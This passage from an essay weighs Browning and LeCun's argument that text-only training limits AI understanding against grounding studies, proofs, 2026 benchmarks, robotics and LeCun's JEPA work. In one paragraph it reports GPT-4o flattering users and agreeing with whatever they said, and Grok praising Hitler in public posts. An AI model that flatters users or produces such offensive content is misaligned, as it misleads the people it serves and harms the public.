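The strongest evidence for a limit comes from *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, which Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They compared human and LLM ratings of about 4,442 words. Some ratings covered features with no direct link to the senses, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others covered how strongly people experience a thing through each sense, or through actions with body parts such as the hands or feet. The models' ratings were most similar to people's on the nonsensory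 features, less similar on the sensory ones, and least similar on the motor ones. Models also trained on images came closer to human ratings on features related to vision.

This is the pattern that Browning and LeCun's argument predicts. It seems to conflict with the work of Marjieh and colleagues, but the two teams asked for different things. A model can learn from music theory that two notes an octave apart sound alike. Rating thousands of ordinary words for how much the foot or the mouth is involved requires a kind of knowledge that people rarely write down, because every reader already has it. (Ratings are also an indirect measure. A model that rates "kick" badly might still describe a kick very well.)

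An older study that Trott describes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* points to the same conclusion. In 2018, researchers built a model that could use a large body of text and Google's images to predict which words people find similar. It did best on concrete words when it relied mainly on the images, and best on abstract words when it relied mainly on the text.

Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, made the bolder claim that text-only models don't learn even how language looks and sounds. One model they tried correctly described the letter H as two vertical lines joined by a horizontal one, but then denied that the top half mirrors the bottom half. Their H-Test has ten tasks in which a model must sort short texts into two groups, working out the rule from up to 50 sorted examples. In one task, every text in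 the first group contained a capital letter in an odd place, and in another the words rhymed.

Each task had 200 test items, and guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Six text-only models averaged between 44.8 and 60.4 percent. More examples hardly helped, and larger models of the same family rarely did better. Asking the models to reason step by step usually lowered their accuracy. On a task where the rule depended on the final punctuation mark, one model ignored the full stop and discussed whether "Kangaroo in the park Umbrella" suggested a peaceful natural setting.

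The results probably have less to do with missing senses than Lee and Lim suggest. Capital letters and full stops are part of the text, so a simple program can find them without vision. LLMs have trouble with them partly because the models receive text as tokens, which often hide the individual letters. Rhyme is a fairer test of missing hearing, and the best of the six models, Claude 2, scored 77.5 percent on it. GPT-4o, a multimodal model, did far better on the whole test, with a score similar to an earlier GPT-4 result of over 80 percent. Lee and Lim could not explain the improvement, so it is unclear whether images made the difference.

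### A proof about learning meaning from text

Experiments can only establish what particular models have learned. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues asked what a perfect learner could learn from unlimited text. They started from a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who doubted that anyone could work out what programs do just by reading code. One reply is that programmers write tests into their code, such as "x = 3; assert x == 3". The second part asserts that x equals 3, and because programmers expect their assertions to be true, a reader can infer what the first part means.

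Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner with better evidence than any real text would provide. It can choose any two expressions and any surrounding code, and find out whether the expressions have the same value there. They asked whether the learner can use a finite number of these checks to represent every expression in a way that shows which ones are equal.

A learner can represent which expressions are equal if each expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in arithmetic. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order to find the first one with the same value, and records that string's position. Two expressions get the same position exactly when they are equal.

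The learner can fail when values depend on context. The researchers built a family of miniature languages, each with its own hidden number M, which may be infinite. Every program contains a function that compares a number n, written out in the code, with M and returns "True" if n is smaller. If M is infinite, the function equals "True" in every check, but the learner has to stop at some point, say after trying values of n up to 1,000. Every check would give the same result if M were 1,001. The learner therefore represents the two languages identically, although they differ for every n from 1,001 upward. The same problem arises after any number of checks, because some finite M would always give the same results as an infinite one.

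The proof is valid, but its standard is very strict, because the learner can't make a single error across infinitely many contexts. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities. Their model also assumes that meaning depends only on the surrounding text, whereas in English "the dog" can refer to different animals depending on who is speaking and where. They write that they "do not prove anything about natural languages", though they expect natural language to be, if anything, harder than code to learn from text.

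The proof is also weak support for sensory grounding in particular. Someone who could run the programs would see "True" or "False" for each n they tried, which is exactly what the learner's checks reveal, so they would be stuck in the same way. The difficulty comes from having only finitely many examples of an infinite pattern, and the senses also supply only finitely many.

### What people blind from birth know about color

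People can learn a lot about things they have never perceived. Trott recounts studies since the 1980s suggesting that people born blind can understand color, which the philosopher John Locke thought impossible. When they judge which colors are most alike, their answers often correlate well with those of sighted people, though the answers of blind people vary more from person to person.

In 2021, Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to name a common color for various objects, and then to judge how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a color. Sighted people agreed with one another more about the colors, but the two groups did equally well on the second question. Both knew that two bananas or two fire trucks will probably match and two pairs of pants may not, and they gave similar reasons, such as how plants grow or what people need an object for. Some blind participants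 thought that polar bears are black, to absorb heat in the cold. Their explanation was intelligent, even though polar bears have white fur over black skin.

The comparison with LLMs is limited because blind people have other senses and a body, and they learn language by talking with others about things they can both touch. Kim and her colleagues also argue that people fit what they hear into causal theories, and that the text-analysis programs of the time did not. Whether newer LLMs do so is a separate question.

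The study helps separate knowledge about color from the experience of seeing it, which are easy to confuse in this debate. The blind participants knew a good deal about what color is for and how it varies, but they did not know what it is like to see red. Like Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, they could not have learned this from more facts. An LLM may also lack the experience, but that alone does not stop it from predicting which fruits will match in color.

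Text seems to convey knowledge well when much of what people write depends on that knowledge. This includes facts and causes, most abstract subjects, the relations between colors, the positions of major cities, and much of ordinary conversation. Gary Lupyan and Bodo Winter, whom Trott cites, found that a five-word utterance had a 73 percent chance of containing a word at least as abstract as "idea". Text only partly conveys fine spatial detail and the sensory qualities of ordinary objects, and it conveys the details of bodily movement poorly.

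LeCun's favorite example of planning is a trip from his office in New York to Paris, which involves several levels of detail. An LLM can plan the taxi to the airport and the flight, and probably the elevator ride down to the street. It can't specify, millisecond by millisecond, what his muscles should do to get him out of his chair. LeCun granted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a suitably trained LLM could plan the trip "down to a certain level where things can be formulated in terms of words".

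## How the essay's claims compare with AI systems up to late 2026

Browning and LeCun illustrated their argument with four failings of 2022 LLMs. The models had short memories, could explain long division without being able to do it, were easy to trick, and said things they could identify as offensive. Newer models have mostly overcome these failings, but none has disappeared entirely.

Browning and LeCun wrote that LLMs have "the attention span and memory of roughly a paragraph". This was an underestimate even then, since GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, can take in a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, which is enough for *War and Peace*. But a conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, so nothing carries over to the next conversation unless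 other software saves notes and feeds them back in.

Long division was an odd choice of example because, although it is know-how, it consists entirely of writing symbols in the right order, so a model that learns from text can practice it. Early LLMs tried to produce the answer in one go, whereas newer ones write out the steps or run a calculator program. They still make occasional mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test from questions that are easy for people but that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They could still find such questions in basic arithmetic in May and June 2026, although the five models included a small, cheap one.

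Browning and LeCun also wrote that people could trick an LLM by contradicting themselves every few minutes, changing languages or insisting on something false. A longer memory removes one cause of this problem, because the model can compare a new remark with earlier ones. When users change languages, most now want the model to reply in the new one. But models can still be too agreeable. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered people and went along with whatever they said. Models are also inconsistent when nobody is trying to trick them. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested got 96 to 98 percent of the questions right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly on every try.

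Fine-tuning has made offensive answers rare in ordinary use but has not eliminated them. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts. xAI blamed instructions that had led Grok to copy the tone of the users it was answering. Grok could presumably have explained what was wrong with those posts, so the essay's distinction between stating a rule and following it still applies. It is less clear that the distinction has anything to do with language, because people also break rules they can state.

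### Mathematics and shallow understanding

The essay claimed more broadly that LLMs understand everything only shallowly, like a student who repeats a professor's jargon, but students like that do not settle famous open problems. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed the proof.

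Alpöge and Claude found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis together. Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might combine, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof therefore doesn't show what Claude would have done alone. But Claude could not have copied the crucial suggestion from its training data, because the problem had been unsolved for 167 years.

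AI systems have also succeeded outside pure mathematics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. With tools, it scored 74.2 percent on *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields. The best model scored 8 percent when the exam came out in early 2025.

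Browning and LeCun have a partial answer, since language should leave out the least in mathematics. Their essay describes a formal language of symbols and strict rules as the ideal of the philosophers they oppose. A proof can be written down in full, unlike the skill of surfing, which explains why LLMs might do better at proofs. But this doesn't support the claim that LLMs' understanding is shallow about everything.

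These results still do not directly refute the essay's literal thesis, because Claude Fable 5.2 is multimodal. Developers also train such models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and a reward signal makes successful behavior more likely. They also let models use tools such as search engines and proof checkers. LeCun made a similar distinction in his conversation with James Manyika, saying that systems which generate many candidate answers and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs" (LeCun and Manyika).

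### Text-only models that reason

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a cleaner test because it has never processed an image. Its developers started from a network that had learned to predict text. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, they then gave the network mathematics and programming problems without worked solutions, and a program rewarded correct answers. During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 contest for strong American high school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, and it began to write longer chains of reasoning and go back over its own steps.

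Checking the final answer does not work for proofs, because the argument itself must be correct. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek trained one LLM to grade proofs, using scores from human experts, and rewarded another for writing proofs that the grader approved. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. One of the five was a geometry problem about two intersecting circles, which it solved without being able to see or draw a figure. The system also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students in which the best human score was 90.

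Browning and LeCun could object that reinforcement learning is not training on language alone. This objection has some merit. A model that tries, fails and adjusts is practicing, and Browning and LeCun say that people get their deep understanding partly from experimenting. The program that marks the answers also supplies information not in the original text, namely whether each attempt was right.

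However, Browning and LeCun argue that LLMs are limited because language is the wrong kind of representation, and R1 still receives and produces only text or other symbols. It gets none of the images, sounds or physical contact that they say are missing. Its reward adds facts about arithmetic but not about physical objects such as boxes and playpens. Also, LaMDA, the essay's own example, had already been fine-tuned on people's ratings of its answers, so if feedback of this kind puts R1 outside the thesis, it puts LaMDA outside it too.

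The DeepSeek models are therefore strong evidence that text-only training can produce depth in some subjects. They are not evidence that it produces a good grasp of how objects move, since neither their developers nor the contests required that.

### Models that see badly

The best recent evidence for the essay's side comes from tests of vision. In the Google test of easy questions, visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. One question was how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with questions about pictures than with text. A model that has misread a picture will reason from the wrong facts. The 73 percent figure depends partly on how many of the questions involve pictures, but the small benefit from reasoning is harder to dismiss.

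Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested AI models on what people infer at a glance, with 522 tasks such as judging whether a car would fit between two parked cars, or why someone in a video has stopped running after a bus. People got 93.1 percent right. The best of the 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6 percent, and only 6.6 percent when the researchers removed the pictures and videos. Most of the failures they analyzed came from misreading something visible or missing something implied, and only 5 percent came from faulty logic.

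The comparison favored people, because the researchers kept only tasks whose answers all the reviewers agreed on. The scores are also rising quickly. OpenAI's cheaper Sol model went from 31.2 percent in version 6 to 46.6 percent in version 6.1. Still, a gap of 40 points is large for questions that need no special knowledge. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

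*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) surveys 55 existing tests and reports more mixed results. GPT-6 Astra matched people at reasoning about flat layouts and beat them at mathematics problems with diagrams, but did worse than people at counting and at recognizing what is in a picture.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with diagrams | 92.5 | 78.7 | Rasheed and colleagues |
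| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 | Rasheed and colleagues |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions | 89.6 | 94.1 | Rasheed and colleagues |
| Reasoning about driving scenes | 80.8 | 88.1 | Rasheed and colleagues |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 | Rasheed and colleagues |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 | Rasheed and colleagues |
| Inferring what a scene implies | 53.6 | 93.1 | Guo and colleagues |

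Models also had trouble with exact measurement. Even the best general-purpose model had about 2.3 times the error of a specialized one when reconstructing a three-dimensional scene from several views.

Browning and LeCun expected failures from systems trained only on text, and their argument suggests that adding images should help. The models in these tests were trained on images too but still interpreted them poorly, which the essay did not predict. Two possible explanations, neither of which involves the limits of language, are that developers train the models on too few images and videos, or the wrong ones, and that the usual training methods do not extract enough from them. LeCun now holds the second view.

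### Robots and cars

The essay's argument applies most directly to machines that have to move. In 2023 Google DeepMind built a robot controller called RT-2 from a model trained on text and images from the web. The researchers wrote each movement of a robot arm as a short string of numbers, so that the model could produce movements the way it produced words. They also trained it further on recordings of robots at work. When asked to pick up the extinct animal, RT-2 chose a toy dinosaur. On objects and situations not in the recordings, it succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor.

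The system learned which animals are extinct from the web and how to close a gripper around a toy from robot recordings. This difference fits the essay's account of what language conveys well and badly, but it also shows that an LLM can be a useful part of a robot. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence used the same general approach in a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never entered, though it made many mistakes.

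General-purpose models have made progress too. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 78 percent of the robot navigation tasks that Rasheed and colleagues gave it, and the next best model succeeded in 70 percent. But navigation is much easier than handling objects, and a 22 percent failure rate is too high for a household robot to be very useful.

Self-driving cars are further along. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since 2020. Its cars learn from cameras, radar and laser sensors, so they are not a counterexample to the essay, but they are evidence against the broader suspicion that neural networks can't handle the physical world. LeCun usually replies that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while the companies have needed vastly more data. Like his comparison between LLMs and a four-year-old, this argument is about how efficiently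 systems learn.

### LeCun's alternative

According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), LeCun repeated his view of LLMs at a conference in Paris in July 2026, though he called them useful and good with sequences of symbols. He also told Manyika that if a system's outputs are programs or mathematical proofs, "you can run and check them", and the system can then learn from its own attempts. For most other questions a person has to judge the answer, and he argued that developers can't cover every question that way.

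LeCun thinks human-level AI needs a world model that covers the system's own actions, so that the system can plan by trying them out in the model first. He told his audience at Brown University that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their actions. This seems too strong for agents that write software, which often anticipate what a change to a program will do and then run the program to find out. The claim is more plausible for robots.

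LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts an abstract summary of a scene instead of its pixels. One network, the encoder, turns each part of a video into a summary called an embedding. A second network predicts the next part's embedding from the current one. The system can then ignore the exact movement of the leaves on a tree and keep track of the car in front of them. The encoder can fail by giving every video the same embedding, which makes the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. Much of the research is about preventing this. LeCun compares the method to the gas laws, which predict pressure from volume and temperature and leave out where each molecule is (LeCun and Manyika).

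His company, AMI Labs, announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion to develop this approach, at a valuation of about $4.5 billion including the new money, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. The investors include the chipmaker Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment firm.

The published results are at an early stage. In October 2026 five AMI researchers, including LeCun, described H-JEPA, which extends JEPA from a single timescale to several (French Tech Journal (2026)). A paper in March, *LeWorldModel*, addressed the training of JEPA systems, which French Tech Journal called "notoriously fragile". FutureSearch, a forecasting company, points out the limits of two other results from AMI-linked researchers that look more like wins over LLMs. A small JEPA model beat a much larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but the researchers used their own measure and Alibaba's model was well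 behind the best. A robot planner improved an arm's success rate, but on a test specific to one laboratory. Neither result shows whether JEPA would outperform the leading multimodal models at understanding the physical world.

LeCun said at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

### The forecast of March 2023

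At the New York University debate in March 2023, LeCun predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use autoregressive models, which generate their output one piece, or token, at a time, each depending on those before it. He argued that if each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. If *e* were one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right about 37 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never.

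LeCun's formula is correct if errors are independent and nothing can repair them. Reasoning models break the second assumption because they can detect and correct their mistakes. The models that Guo and colleagues tested generated an average of about 4,000 tokens of reasoning per task, and developers have them do this because it generally improves their answers. Outside checks help even more. A proof checker rejects faulty steps before they affect later ones, which makes it possible to get 17 million correct lines of Lean from an autoregressive model, a result the formula would rule out.

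LeCun's forecast runs until March 2028. In late 2026 the leading LLMs are still autoregressive and more people use them than ever, so he will be right only if this changes very quickly. He might argue that models which search among candidate answers have already moved away from the design he criticized, but they still generate each candidate one token at a time, and his forecast was about whether people would use autoregressive models, not whether they would add anything to them.

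Browning's later papers also put more weight on how LLMs produce text. *Personhood and AI* (2023) argues that LLMs are not persons because a person has to respond to norms and answer for what they do, and it cites the models' dishonesty, inconsistency and offensiveness as evidence. *Getting It Right* (2024) argues that predicting the next word is incompatible with reliably saying appropriate things, which takes planning and forethought. Browning thinks fine-tuning helps but mostly makes the answers blander. He is as pessimistic about LLMs as he was in 2022, but his reasons have less to do with what language leaves out and would apply equally to an autoregressive model trained on video.
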